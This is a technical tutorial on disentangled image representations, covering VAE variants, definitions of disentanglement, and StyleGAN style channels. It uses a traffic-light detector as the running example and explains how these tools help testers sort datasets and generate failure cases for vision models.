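# Disentangled image attributes for inspecting datasets and testing vision models

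## Image attributes as separate variables

A disentangled representation describes an image by a short list of numbers, each of which controls one property that a person can name, such as hue, brightness or background. Machine learning researchers first wanted such representations to find structure in unlabeled data. Testers of vision models can also use them to sort a large collection of images by properties that nobody has annotated, see which of those properties a model depends on, and generate new images on which it fails.

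Someone testing a traffic-light detector might have a few thousand photographs taken from a car, a box around every light, and one accuracy figure, say 94 per cent. The detector could reach that figure by missing 6 lights in every 100 under all conditions, or by missing none by day and half of those at dusk, if 12 lights in every 100 appear at dusk. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs to know how dark each image is, but the labels hold only the boxes. An attribute is any property of an image that a person can name. Brightness is an easy one to measure, since the average pixel value gives a fair estimate of it. The kind of background has no such formula, and paying people to annotate it works only if the tester thought of it beforehand. A learned description of the images can instead provide a list of candidate attributes, and VATLD, a visual tool for examining traffic-light detectors,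 uses this approach.

### A picture made from three numbers

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, use a simple world with one object on a grid. The object can move one cell up, down, left or right, and its colour can step along a circular scale. If it leaves the grid at one edge, it comes back at the opposite edge. Its column x, row y and colour c determine the whole picture. If each takes N values, there are N³ pictures, or 1,000 for N = 10, and a graphics program can draw any of them from its three numbers.

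Someone testing a real system has the images but not the numbers that describe them. A neural network called an *encoder* takes an image and returns a list of numbers, the *latent code*. The space of all such codes is the *latent space*. A second network, the *generator*, turns a code into an image. In an autoencoder, the two networks train together so that the output image resembles the input, and the generator is called the decoder. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (Fragemann, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2022) describes the generative adversarial network, in which a generator trains against a discriminator, a network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. This design has no encoder, so it can produce new test images but can't provide a code for an existing photograph.

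Each number in the code is a *factor*, a learned variable that may not match any attribute. To check whether it does, researchers usually run a *traversal*. They encode one image, change one factor in small steps while holding the others fixed, and lay out the images generated at each step in a row. Higgins and colleagues trained an autoencoder called CCI-VAE on greyscale images of the grid world and varied each factor from −2 to 2. Their encoder came close to the map (x, y, c) → (λ₁x, λ₂y, λ₃c), where the λs are constants, so each factor was roughly a rescaled copy of one attribute. The code lost the grid world's wrap-around, placing the first and last columns at opposite ends of a line even though they are neighbours in the grid.

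Now suppose training had ended with z₁ = x + c and z₂ = x − c. The code keeps all the information, since x = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and c = (z₁ − z₂)/2. But changing z₁ alone both moves the object sideways and changes its shade, so the code is *entangled*. A tester who sorted images by z₁ and found poor accuracy at the high end could not tell whether position or shade caused the errors.

### Competing definitions

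*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives the informal account of disentanglement that later authors cite. It describes an image as the result of interacting light sources, object shapes and surface materials, which can combine misleadingly, as when a shadow looks like the edge of an object. Disentangling means learning a representation that separates these sources, which tend to vary independently. Disentanglement differs from invariance in that an invariant feature, such as one in a good object classifier, does not change with brightness, whereas a disentangled representation records brightness separately from the other factors. Bengio and colleagues advise disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical, because it is often hard to know in advance which properties a later task will need. A tester who does not yet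 know what makes the detector fail has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues did not supply a criterion that would let two people agree on whether a given representation is disentangled, and they called the choice of training objective an open question.

The most literal criterion requires one factor per attribute. According to Fragemann and colleagues, Eastwood and Williams proposed three requirements in 2018, and Ridgeway and Mozer independently proposed the same three that year. *Modularity* means that each factor responds to at most one attribute. *Compactness* means that each attribute affects only one factor. *Explicitness* means that the attributes can be recovered from the code, which is the vector of factors. In symbols, let y = (y₁, …, yₙ) be the true attributes of an image and m(y) its code. Modularity requires the i-th factor to be a function of yᵢ alone, mᵢ(y) = φᵢ(yᵢ). Explicitness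 requires some function h with h(m(y)) = y for every y.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, worked out which codes slip through when one requirement stands alone. Here are their counterexamples, applied to the column x and shade c of the grid object:

| Code | Modular | Explicit | Trouble for a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a constant | yes | no | all images look the same |
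| (x + c, x − c), a rotated code | no | yes | each factor mixes two attributes |
| ((x, c), (x, c)), a duplicate | no | yes | each factor contains everything |
| ((x, x), c), a redundant copy | yes | yes | changing one copy of x gives a code that no image has |

Zhang and Sugiyama conclude that modularity and explicitness together should define disentanglement, and they prove that if a code has both properties, one can read each attribute from its own factor. The last row still matters for generating images, because the code ((1, 4), c) puts the object in two columns at once, and a generator that receives it may draw anything. To exclude such codes, one must also require that every code in the space correspond to some image.

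Compactness has less support. Fragemann and colleagues repeat an example from Ridgeway and Mozer in which the true attribute is an object's rotation, given as a single angle, but the model encodes it as the angle's sine and cosine. The angle jumps from 2π back to 0 when the object completes a turn, while its sine and cosine change smoothly, so two numbers are arguably better than one. Bengio and colleagues had already expected that some factors, such as position in space, would need a group of numbers.

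Everything above assumes that somebody knows the true attributes, but disentanglement can also be defined through statistical independence, which doesn't require this knowledge. This definition requires the factors to vary independently across the data, p(z₁, …, z_d) = p(z₁) ⋯ p(z_d), which one can estimate from the codes alone. But real attributes are correlated. Night scenes, for example, contain more headlight glare than day scenes. A code that gives darkness and glare separate factors therefore has dependent factors, while a code with independent factors has to mix the two attributes or lose part of one, so the two definitions contradict each other on such data. Zhang and Sugiyama found a related loophole in definitions based on the mutual information between factors and attributes, which take the distribution of attributes as fixed although test data often differ from training data.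 Independence also doesn't determine a unique code, since without further assumptions an entangled code can fit the same data equally well (see the next section).

In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) define factors by how they change the image rather than by their statistics. In the strictest version, two factors are independent if no pixel depends on both. For two single-number factors, the condition is (∂g/∂zᵢ) ⊙ (∂g/∂zⱼ) = 0 for every code, where g is the generator and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Correlations in the data do not affect this condition. The hue of a lamp and the colour of the sky behind it meet the condition. Scene brightness and the lamp's hue do not, because darkening a scene changes every pixel, including those that the lamp's hue changes. A looser version lets two factors share pixels as long as neither factor's set of pixels contains the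 other's, and scene brightness fails that too. Matthes and colleagues offer further criteria, but acknowledge that mechanistic independence has no universal form comparable to statistical independence.

Higgins and colleagues start from changes. A symmetry, in their sense, is a transformation that alters some aspects of the world and leaves others as they were, such as moving the object one cell to the right. The moves of the grid world form a group G, a set of transformations that one can chain and undo, and the group splits into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes: G = Gx × Gy × Gc. Let f take a state of the world w to its code. Then f is disentangled with respect to that split if

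- f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every move g, so that changing the world and then encoding gives the same code as encoding and then making the matching change to the code;
- the code space splits into Zx × Zy × Zc, and each part moves only under its own set of changes.

A part of the code may have any number of dimensions, so the definition does not require compactness. A code can represent each attribute as a point on a circle, using exp(2πix/N) for the column and similar expressions for the others. This takes six real numbers instead of three and restores the wrap-around that CCI-VAE lost. The definition also rules out giving rotation about each axis its own part. Turning an object 90° about one axis and then about another gives a different result from the same turns in reverse order, so a disentangled code has to keep all three-dimensional rotations in one part.

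The definition from Higgins and colleagues is weak because it judges a code only with respect to a given split into factors, and that split may not be a useful one. For example, a circle of six colours splits into a part with two states and a part with three. A jump of three steps changes only the first part, and a jump of two steps changes only the second. A code built on that split meets the definition, although nobody would have a name for either factor. (Higgins and colleagues illustrate the point with a cycle of four steps, which does not split this way.) They assume a useful split is already known, and suggest that an agent might discover one by acting on the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes a stronger version of that claim in its title. A tester who has only still photographs cannot discover a split this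 way.

There is no agreed definition of disentanglement, because each one either takes the attributes as given or can return factors that nobody recognises. In *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), which includes a model of motion perception, the disentanglement score depends strongly on which factors the researcher chooses beforehand, and even velocity can be expressed in either Cartesian or polar coordinates. According to *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), the strict formulation often applies only to toy datasets with preset factors. *A review of disentangled representation learning for visual data processing and analysis* (2023) similarly recommends one dimension per attribute only for simple synthetic images, and groups of dimensions for more complicated data.

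Testing needs only a looser standard, in which each factor controls one attribute that the tester recognises and leaves the others nearly unchanged. It is hard to measure whether the others change little enough. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found in its experiments that, when attributes depended on each other, scores meant to measure disentanglement failed to separate it from how well one attribute predicted another.

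### What counts as a failure

The *model under test* is the classifier or detector being tested, here the traffic-light detector, and is a separate network from the encoder and the generator. The *oracle* is the rule for deciding whether its output on a test image counts as a failure. For the detector, the rule might be that every real light must have a predicted box that overlaps the true box by at least half. This is easy to apply to a labelled photograph, but a generated image has no label of its own. The obvious place to get the true box is the original photograph, since the light is still in the same place if the generator has only made the scene darker. If the generator has also shifted the light, that box is wrong, and the generator's mistake is counted as the detector's. A tester can therefore trust the oracle only to the extent that the latent space keeps the attributes separate.

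Many failures worth finding come from *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training images instead of the property the task is about. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example from models that predict named concepts in an image. Baldness and beards are likely to occur together in the data, so such a model may learn to predict a beard from a bald head. Training can encourage this because the correlation improves accuracy on difficult tasks. The model would then wrongly predict a beard on a clean-shaven bald man.

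Whether a change in a model's output is a fault depends on what changed in the image. An attribute is *task-relevant* if changing it can alter the correct answer. For a model that classifies the state of a traffic light, the colour of the lit lamp is task-relevant, so changing red to green should change the output. An attribute is *spurious* if it should not affect the answer but does change the model's output. Background is spurious for this model if it classifies a red light correctly against sky but incorrectly against trees, but not for a model whose output is unaffected by background. An attribute can also be task-relevant for one task and spurious for another. Lamp colour should not affect a detector that only has to find traffic lights, whatever their state, so it is spurious if the detector misses more green lights than red ones because of their colour.

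To look for such a dependence, the tester makes a *counterfactual image*, a version of an image with one attribute changed, and compares the model's outputs on the two. The comparison is informative only if the new image is a *valid test image*, meaning it belongs to the intended domain and its correct label is known. If a street scene is so dark that the lamp is no longer visible, its correct label is unclear, and the model's failure to detect the lamp is little evidence of the dependence.

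### The order of the work

The steps are to learn, check, summarise, search and confirm, and each uses the output of the one before. Learning produces a generator, usually with an encoder, and a set of unnamed factors. In the check, the tester identifies the factors that each control a single recognisable attribute, names them, and sets the rest aside. The tester can then summarise a dataset by using the encoder to assign each image its values for the named factors. These values show where images are scarce and, when compared with the errors of the model under test, where errors cluster. The search begins in those regions. The generator makes new images there, the model under test runs on them, and the oracle marks the apparent failures. Confirming separates the model's mistakes from the generator's, and the developers receive the confirmed failures as grounds for collecting data or retraining.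 An error in one step also affects the later ones. If a factor named "brightness" also shifts the lamp from red towards orange, and nobody notices during the check, the search will find many failures on "dark" images, and a developer may collect night photographs that don't fix the problem.

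## Learning separate factors with a variational autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder learns only to reproduce its input, which it can do even if its code mixes attributes together. Most attempts to get separate factors start from the *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, which adds random noise to the code during training and has a loss that penalizes the information in the code. β-VAE, FactorVAE and related methods differ in how they set that penalty.

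### One training step

Suppose the input is a 64 × 64 colour photograph of a traffic light and the code has ten factors. A training step runs as follows.

1. For each factor, the encoder outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
2. The program draws a random number ε from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and sets the factor to z = μ + σε.
3. The decoder turns the ten values of z into an image.
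4. The loss compares this image with the photograph and adds a penalty for each factor whose μ and σ differ from 0 and 1.
5. The training algorithm adjusts both networks to reduce the loss.

Because ε comes from outside the network, z is a smooth function of μ and σ, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in either would change the image.

In symbols, training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

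Here x is the photograph, q(z|x) is the distribution from which step 2 draws the code, and p(z) is the *prior*, in which all factors are independent and standard normal. The first term rewards a good reconstruction. If the decoder assumes the same noise on every pixel, this term amounts to the squared pixel error with a minus sign. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is a sum over factors, and each factor contributes

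½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 incurs a penalty of ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 0.82 *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A factor with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the image. The model therefore learns to use a factor only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty.

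### β-VAE and the cost in sharpness

In 2017 Higgins and other colleagues multiplied the KL term by a constant β, which gives β-VAE:

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

With β = 1, the model is an ordinary VAE. With β = 4, the factor above adds 3.27 nats to the loss instead of 0.82. Burgess and colleagues (2018) write in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* that well-chosen values of β, usually above 1, give more disentangled codes, but the images often get worse because less information passes through the code.

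For example, suppose a lit lamp covers 3 × 3 pixels, half the lamps are red and half are green, and one factor records the colour, with mean 1 for red, mean −1 for green and standard deviation 0.5 for both. Without that factor, the decoder's best output is the average of the two colours, a muddy yellow. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is off by 0.5 in the red and green channels of all nine pixels. If the decoder's pixel noise has standard deviation 1, the factor can reduce the reconstruction error by at most ½ × 9 × 2 × 0.25 = 2.25 nats. That is more than the factor's penalty of 0.82 nats at β = 1, but less than its penalty of 3.27 nats at β = 4. The β-VAE trained with β = 4 therefore draws every lamp muddy yellow, and the tester loses the attribute that determines the correct answer. Fine texture and sharp edges disappear for the same reason.

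*Disentangled Representation Learning with Wasserstein Total Correlation* (2019) notes that it is less obvious why a larger β should separate attributes. Part of the explanation is that the VAE adds noise to each factor separately. The usual explanation, that the penalty pushes the code towards a prior with independent factors, is incomplete because a code that mixes two attributes can also match that prior.

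Suppose the decoder needs brightness to within 0.1, because brightness affects nearly every pixel, but can tolerate an error of 0.5 in hue. If each attribute has its own factor, the encoder can set the two noise levels to 0.1 and 0.5. Averaged over a dataset whose codes together fill the prior, a factor with noise σ adds −ln σ nats to the KL penalty, so the total is 2.30 + 0.69 = 3.00. If each factor is instead an equal mixture of brightness and hue, noise in either one affects brightness, so both need σ = 0.1 and the penalty rises to 4.61. The difference is 1.6 nats, or 6.4 when weighted by β = 4. This advantage of separate factors disappears when two attributes need equal precision. The penalty also favours the directions that matter most to the pixel error, which may not be ones a person would name.

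### Letting information in gradually

Burgess and colleagues proposed a loss with a target for the KL term:

E[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|.

The target C, called the capacity, starts at zero and rises during training, while the constant γ weights the penalty for any departure from it. As *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports it, the reasoning is that a network with little capacity must use it for the attribute that reduces the reconstruction error most. As the capacity rises, the network can add further attributes one at a time. C ends at a value large enough for good reconstructions, so the final images need not be as blurred as a high fixed β would make them.

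Someone still has to choose the schedule, and *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that a hand-set schedule is hard to control and may hurt disentanglement on some datasets. It also calls the best β practically intractable to find. ControlVAE replaces the schedule with a feedback controller that raises or lowers β during training until the KL term reaches a chosen value. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Representation Learning via Filter-Based Adaptive Swapping*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) set that value at 11 nats for a dataset of 8,000 synthetic traffic signs. For comparison, identifying one image among 8,000 takes ln 8,000 ≈ 9.0 nats.

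### Penalising only the dependence between factors

β-VAE charges for all information alike. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, split the KL term, averaged over the dataset, into three parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The distribution q(z) pools the codes of all the images. The first part is the mutual information between image and code, which the decoder needs. The second is the *total correlation*, which is zero exactly when the factors are independent. The third measures how far each factor's distribution is from the prior. Multiplying all three by β suppresses useful information along with dependence. Chen, Li and colleagues, with β-TCVAE, and separately Kim and Mnih (2018), with FactorVAE in *Disentangling by Factorising*, therefore put the extra weight on the total correlation alone.

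Total correlation is hard to compute because q(z) depends on every image in the dataset. FactorVAE estimates it by training a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish two sets of codes. The first set comes straight from the encoder. The program makes the second by shuffling each factor separately across a batch, so that a code may combine the brightness of one image with the hue of another. This destroys any dependence between the factors. If D(z) is the discriminator's estimated probability that a code is unshuffled, the average of ln[D(z)/(1 − D(z))] over unshuffled codes approximates the total correlation. β-TCVAE uses the same objective but, as *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) notes, estimates total correlation by weighted sampling within each batch. This avoids training a second network, but the estimate is biased.

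The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) credits FactorVAE with better reconstructions than β-VAE because it does not increase the penalty on mutual information. Kim and Mnih warn that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement. Even a code of pure noise has zero total correlation. The separated and mixed codes for brightness and hue above both have zero as well, so this part of the penalty does not favor one over the other.

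In practice, the variants are different settings of one model family. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines β, the capacity C and a weight on total correlation in a single loss. Fixing some of these values gives β-VAE or FactorVAE. No setting has performed best in every test. Zong and colleagues trained five unsupervised models on four synthetic datasets and averaged the results over five random starts. The scores below are mutual information gaps, which are high when a single factor carries most of the information about an attribute (a later section covers these scores).

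| Model | dSprites (2D shapes) | 3dShapes (coloured rooms) | 3dChairs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.134 | 0.322 | 0.080 | 0.177 |
| β-VAE with rising capacity | 0.360 | 0.349 | 0.063 | 0.116 |
| FactorVAE | 0.123 | 0.249 | 0.057 | 0.276 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.255 | 0.481 | 0.084 | 0.310 |
| ControlVAE | 0.494 | 0.513 | 0.138 | 0.442 |

Rising capacity nearly triples plain β-VAE's score on the flat shapes but lowers it on the traffic signs, which supports the complaint about schedules. β-TCVAE does well on 3dShapes, but Zong and colleagues found that this came with lower image quality, so moving the penalty to total correlation does not remove the trade-off. Every model in the table did poorly on the chairs, which have 1,393 styles.

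### Why images alone cannot settle the matter

Tuning these penalties cannot guarantee separate attributes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without *inductive biases*, which are assumptions, built into the model and the data, that favour some solutions over others.

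Let brightness b and hue h be independent standard normal variables, and let a generator g turn each pair (b, h) into an image. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u = (b + h)/√2, v = (b − h)/√2.

The new factors u and v are also independent standard normal variables, because the distribution of (b, h) stays the same after any rotation. Consider a second generator that rotates (u, v) back to (b, h) and then applies g. It produces every image with the same probability as the first generator, even though raising u by 1 now raises both brightness and hue by 0.71. Therefore, no number of images can show which generator is right.

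The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors that have a probability density. If the factors are not normally distributed, one can transform each into a normal variable, rotate them together, and transform them back. So there is always an equivalent model whose factors all change when one factor of the first model changes. Locatello's thesis *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) gives this as the reason that a code disentangled for one model is entangled for the other.

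β-VAE may still succeed, because its separate noise on each factor and the architecture of its decoder are both inductive biases. But the tester has little control over whether those biases favour brightness and hue or some mixture of the two. Locatello and colleagues also trained the existing methods and found that each achieved the property its loss encouraged, but that well-disentangled models seemingly could not be identified without supervision. Someone who trains twenty models from different random starts therefore needs labels to know which one to keep.

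### When attributes occur together

Earlier evaluations had generally assumed that attributes vary independently, so Träuble and colleagues (2020) correlated pairs of attributes in the training data to study how this affects the learned code (*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*).

When attributes are correlated, a total-correlation penalty can favor factors that mix them. If darkness and headlight glare are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, a code with one factor for each has a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats, which a penalty weight of 10 turns into 5.1. A code that uses their sum and difference instead has a total correlation of zero, because these are uncorrelated and, for normal variables, therefore independent. The penalty is therefore lower for this 45-degree mixture, whose first factor runs from dull days without glare to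 dark nights with heavy glare.

More photographs from the same roads don't help much. Under these assumptions, only about 6 images in 1,000 are at least one standard deviation darker than average but have less glare than average. A set of 3,000 photographs would contain about 17 of these images, which are the ones that distinguish darkness from glare. The tester has to seek out more of them, supply supervision, or do both.

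### A few labels, or comparisons between images

The most direct remedy is to label an attribute on some of the images and train one factor to predict it. Comparisons can replace labels when an attribute is hard to quantify. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, Chen and Batmanghelich (2020) wanted a factor for the severity of a lung disease that doctors measure with several breathing tests. They told the model how similar pairs of patients were, rather than giving it a severity score for each patient.

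The model divides the code into a part u for the attribute of interest and a part v for everything else. It assigns two images a lower probability of being similar the farther apart their u parts are. Training uses both similar and dissimilar pairs. Dual swap disentangling, a rival method, used only similar pairs and scored 0.01 on handwritten digits, probably because it gave all images nearly the same u. The multiplier β applies only to u, to keep unrelated information out of it. With β = 1, the thickness and slant of handwritten digits leaked into u, which was meant for the digit's identity. The best β was between 2 and 10, depending on the dataset.

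For the direction of lighting in photographs of faces, Chen and Batmanghelich's method had a mutual information gap of 0.42, against 0.29 for β-TCVAE and 0.07 for β-VAE, even though the unsupervised models used the settings that gave the best held-out score. Chen and Batmanghelich labelled 0.01 per cent of the possible pairs in each dataset. For 1,903 training faces that is about 180 comparisons, which a person could make in an afternoon. For the 60,000 handwritten digits it is about 180,000, or three comparisons per image, and labelling every digit directly would have taken less work. They also computed the similarities from known angles and classes, whereas people's judgements would include mistakes. When they added noise to the similarities, the method matched or beat the unsupervised models only up to a noise level of about 0.1, which for yes-or-no answers means one wrong in ten.

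### Swapping factors between paired images

Another form of supervision uses pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. Zong and colleagues built Filter-VAE on this idea and tested it on 8,000 images of traffic signs that they rendered themselves. The images show 8 signs, which have 5 shapes between them, in 10 colours and 100 orientations. They labelled 10 per cent of the pairs, and each label records only that the two images differ in one attribute.

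Given a red and a green stop sign at the same angle, Filter-VAE encodes both and excludes every factor whose KL divergence is below 0.2, assuming it carries no information. Among the remaining factors, it finds the one that differs most between the two signs, presumably colour, and swaps all the others. Since the signs have the same shape and orientation, the swap should leave both reconstructions unchanged, and the loss penalises any change. If two factors each mixed colour and shape, swapping one of them would alter the colour, so training discourages such codes. The method makes no swap when the largest difference exceeds 0.4, because early in training the factors have not settled and the one that differs most may be the wrong one.

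On the traffic signs, Filter-VAE reached a mutual information gap of 0.581, against 0.442 for ControlVAE, which it builds on. With both filters removed, it scored 0.420, so swapping helped only with careful selection of what to swap. Two earlier weakly supervised methods, Ada-GVAE and SW-VAE, scored 0.398 and 0.394, below the unsupervised ControlVAE. On the flat shapes of dSprites, ControlVAE scored higher than Filter-VAE, 0.494 to 0.455.

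I would trust the traffic-sign result less than the others, because Zong and colleagues tuned the two filter bounds and the weight of the swapping loss on that dataset.

However, annotators do not need to find perfectly matched pairs, because pairs that differed in a random number of attributes gave 0.557.

Zong and colleagues also trained a classifier on just the three factors for shape, colour and orientation, then corrupted the images. Accuracy was 91 per cent under strong defocus blur, 45 per cent under a brightness shift and 19 per cent under a contrast change. They explain that the last two corruptions interfere with factors such as shape and colour. An encoder trained on daylight photographs may likewise give wrong values for a photograph taken at dusk, even for attributes unrelated to light.

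### Separate codes for parts of an image

A model can also have the separation built into its structure. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Attribute2Image*, gave foreground and background a code each and composed the picture as

x = x_F + x_B ⊙ g,

where x_F is the foreground image, x_B the background image and g a mask that shows the background only where the foreground does not cover it. Changing the background code left the face or bird in front as it was. The squared reconstruction error on faces fell from 11.8 to 10.0 compared with a model that had one code for everything, and on birds from 14.3 to 12.9.

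The model needs a foreground mask for every training image, as well as attribute labels, 73 per face and 312 per bird. Yan and colleagues considered it very challenging to learn the layers from whole images alone. Their design assumes stable lighting and a distant background, so it suits a traffic light at noon better than one at night, when the same darkness affects both layers. The model separates only the foreground from the background, and nothing in its training encourages the 192 numbers in the face code to separate from one another.

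A tester who cares about one attribute and has labels for it can separate that attribute without masks. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2026) presents DisCoVR, which has one code for what all images share and another for what depends on the label. A classifier tries to predict the label from a picture decoded from the shared code alone, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. On 35,712 photographs of faces labelled for glasses, the pictures decoded from the shared code had faint half-glasses on every face, as expected if that code holds no information about who wears glasses. DisCoVR also coped with wrong labels. When 30 per cent of the colour labels on a set of digits were flipped, it was the only method tested that consistently drew the digits in the average colour. Attributes that correlate with the label remain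 a problem. If the label is "night" and glare is more common at night, the shared code cannot keep glare without revealing the label, so glare moves into the night code.

### Borrowing factors from synthetic images

Synthetic images have perfect labels because a program generates them. In *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025) used such images to train a model to learn factors for texture, colour, shape and scale. They then transferred the model to photographs of plankton, yeast and human cells that had no such labels.

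They generated simple shapes in 5 textures, 7 colours, 3 outlines, 6 sizes and 40 orientations, and trained Ada-GVAE with ten factors on pairs that differed in one attribute. Then they trained it further on the unlabelled microscope images with a β-VAE loss. They did this for 20 models, with β at 1 or 2. The input was not the image itself but 768 features from DINO, a large network that had already trained on ordinary photographs. A small classifier then had to name the type of organism or cell from the ten factors. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

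| Dataset | Ten factors, from pixels | Ten factors, from DINO features | All 768 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton (Lensless) | 75.5 | 94.6 | 99.5 |
| Plankton (WHOI15) | 49.3 | 63.2 | 97.2 |
| Yeast vacuoles | 62.8 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| Human cells (Sipakmed) | 55.7 | 73.0 | 95.0 |

On the first plankton set, classifying with the ten readable numbers lowers accuracy by 5 points, which many users would accept. On the second, accuracy falls by 34 points, so the ten factors miss most of what distinguishes those 15 classes.

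Some of the factors carried over. On the first plankton set, the scale factor had a correlation of −0.91 with the measured area of the organism (the sign is arbitrary), and the colour factor had a correlation of −0.72 with the average red value. Shape matched its measured counterpart less well. The factors also helped explain a mistake. When Dapueto and colleagues left one species, *Arcella*, out of training, the classifier confidently took it for *Euplotes*. The two were close in colour and scale but far apart in shape and texture, so an inspector can see that the classifier overlooked the differences in shape and texture.

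The evidence that the factors stayed separate after the transfer is weaker. Dapueto and colleagues had no labels for the real images, so they could score the adapted models only on the synthetic shapes. The models that used DINO features kept nearly all their disentanglement as measured by OMES, which went from 55 per cent to between 51 and 54. Their DCI score fell further, from 44 per cent to between 33 and 41, and on two of the four datasets the models trained on pixels had a higher DCI score. The DINO version can describe a dataset, but it cannot generate new test images because its decoder returns features rather than pictures.

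### Settings to choose

The number of factors is the easiest choice, because a VAE can leave some unused. Zong and colleagues and Dapueto and colleagues used ten factors for datasets with three to seven attributes, and discarded the inactive ones during or after training. Attributes have to share factors if there are too few, while too many give the tester more traversals to inspect and may spread one attribute over several factors.

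A β value copied from a paper is of little use without the details of the paper's loss. Some programs add up the squared errors across pixel values and others average them. For a 64 × 64 colour image, which has 12,288 pixel values, β = 4 with averaging is equivalent to β = 49,152 with adding. A safer approach is to raise β until the attributes separate, checking the reconstructions and the KL divergence of each factor in nats, and to stop before a task-relevant detail disappears. VATLD, the traffic-light tool, adds further terms to its loss, which a later section covers.

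Supervision is most useful for attributes that the unsupervised model fails to separate. Average brightness needs no labels because it can be computed from the pixels. For other attributes, a few hundred labelled images can at least show which of several trained models to keep. If no model separates darkness from glare, the next step is to collect pairs of images that differ in only one of the two.

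The attributes that the model represents depend on image size. At 128 × 128, the lamp from the earlier example covers 6 × 6 pixels, and encoding its colour reduces the reconstruction loss by up to 9 nats instead of 2.25, well above the penalty of 3.27 nats at β = 4. Larger images need larger networks and more training data. Cropping each photograph to the area around the light enlarges the lamp with less computation and data, but the code then contains nothing about the street outside the crop.

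## Finding attribute controls in a large image generator

A VAE learns its factors while it learns to generate images, and the penalty that separates the factors also blurs the images. An alternative is to search a generator that already produces sharp images for attribute controls. With a GAN, this search can be done after training, but diffusion and flow-matching models usually need an extra encoder that supplies the factors during training.

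### From random seed to style channels

Much of this work uses StyleGAN, a GAN whose code enters at every layer of the generator. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) examined its second version, StyleGAN2. A StyleGAN2 model that generates 1,024 × 1,024 images works as follows.

1. The program draws a list of normally distributed random numbers, the seed z.
2. A small network turns z into an intermediate code w of 512 numbers. The space of these codes is W.
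3. Each layer of the generator multiplies w by its own learned matrix and adds a constant. The results are the layer's *style channels*, one number for each of its feature maps (a feature map is a grid that records where a learned pattern appears). Together the layers have 9,088 style channels, and the space of all their values is S, or StyleSpace.
4. The generator starts from a 4 × 4 array that is the same for every image and doubles the resolution in stages. The style channels set how strongly each feature map contributes.
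5. At each resolution, a separate layer converts the feature maps to red, green and blue. Of the style channels, 3,040 belong to these colour layers and 6,048 to the others.

Layer l has style channels sₗ = Aₗw + bₗ. Raising one number in w by 1 adds the matching column of Aₗ to the channels of each layer l, so it can alter all 9,088 channels at once. According to Wu and colleagues, this is why changing a single number in w usually changes several attributes. Raising one style channel rescales only one feature map.

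This finer control can give the generator codes it was not trained to draw well. Since w has only 512 numbers, the codes it produces fill only a small part of S, and changing one channel alone usually gives a combination that no w produces. Small changes look natural in the examples from Wu and colleagues, but large ones may not.

Early layers mostly control pose and shape, and later ones texture and lighting, according to *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026), which presents the testing tool Detect. The colour layers are more specialised. When Wu and colleagues disturbed channels in these layers, only colours changed. The early colour layers affected the centre of the object, the middle ones the whole object and the late ones the whole image. In a generator of street scenes, the late colour channels would be a sensible place to look for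 the orange cast of dusk.

### What the scores for W and S measure

Detect makes its changes in S because S has a disentanglement score of 0.75, against 0.54 for W. Wu and colleagues measured both scores on generated faces. They generated faces from 500,000 seeds and scored each face with 40 classifiers, trained on labelled photographs of celebrities, for attributes such as grey hair or a smile. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 faces with the highest classifier output and the 10,000 with the lowest, 2 per cent of the total in each case, and tested how well the codes predicted which group a face belonged to.

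| Code | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| s | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

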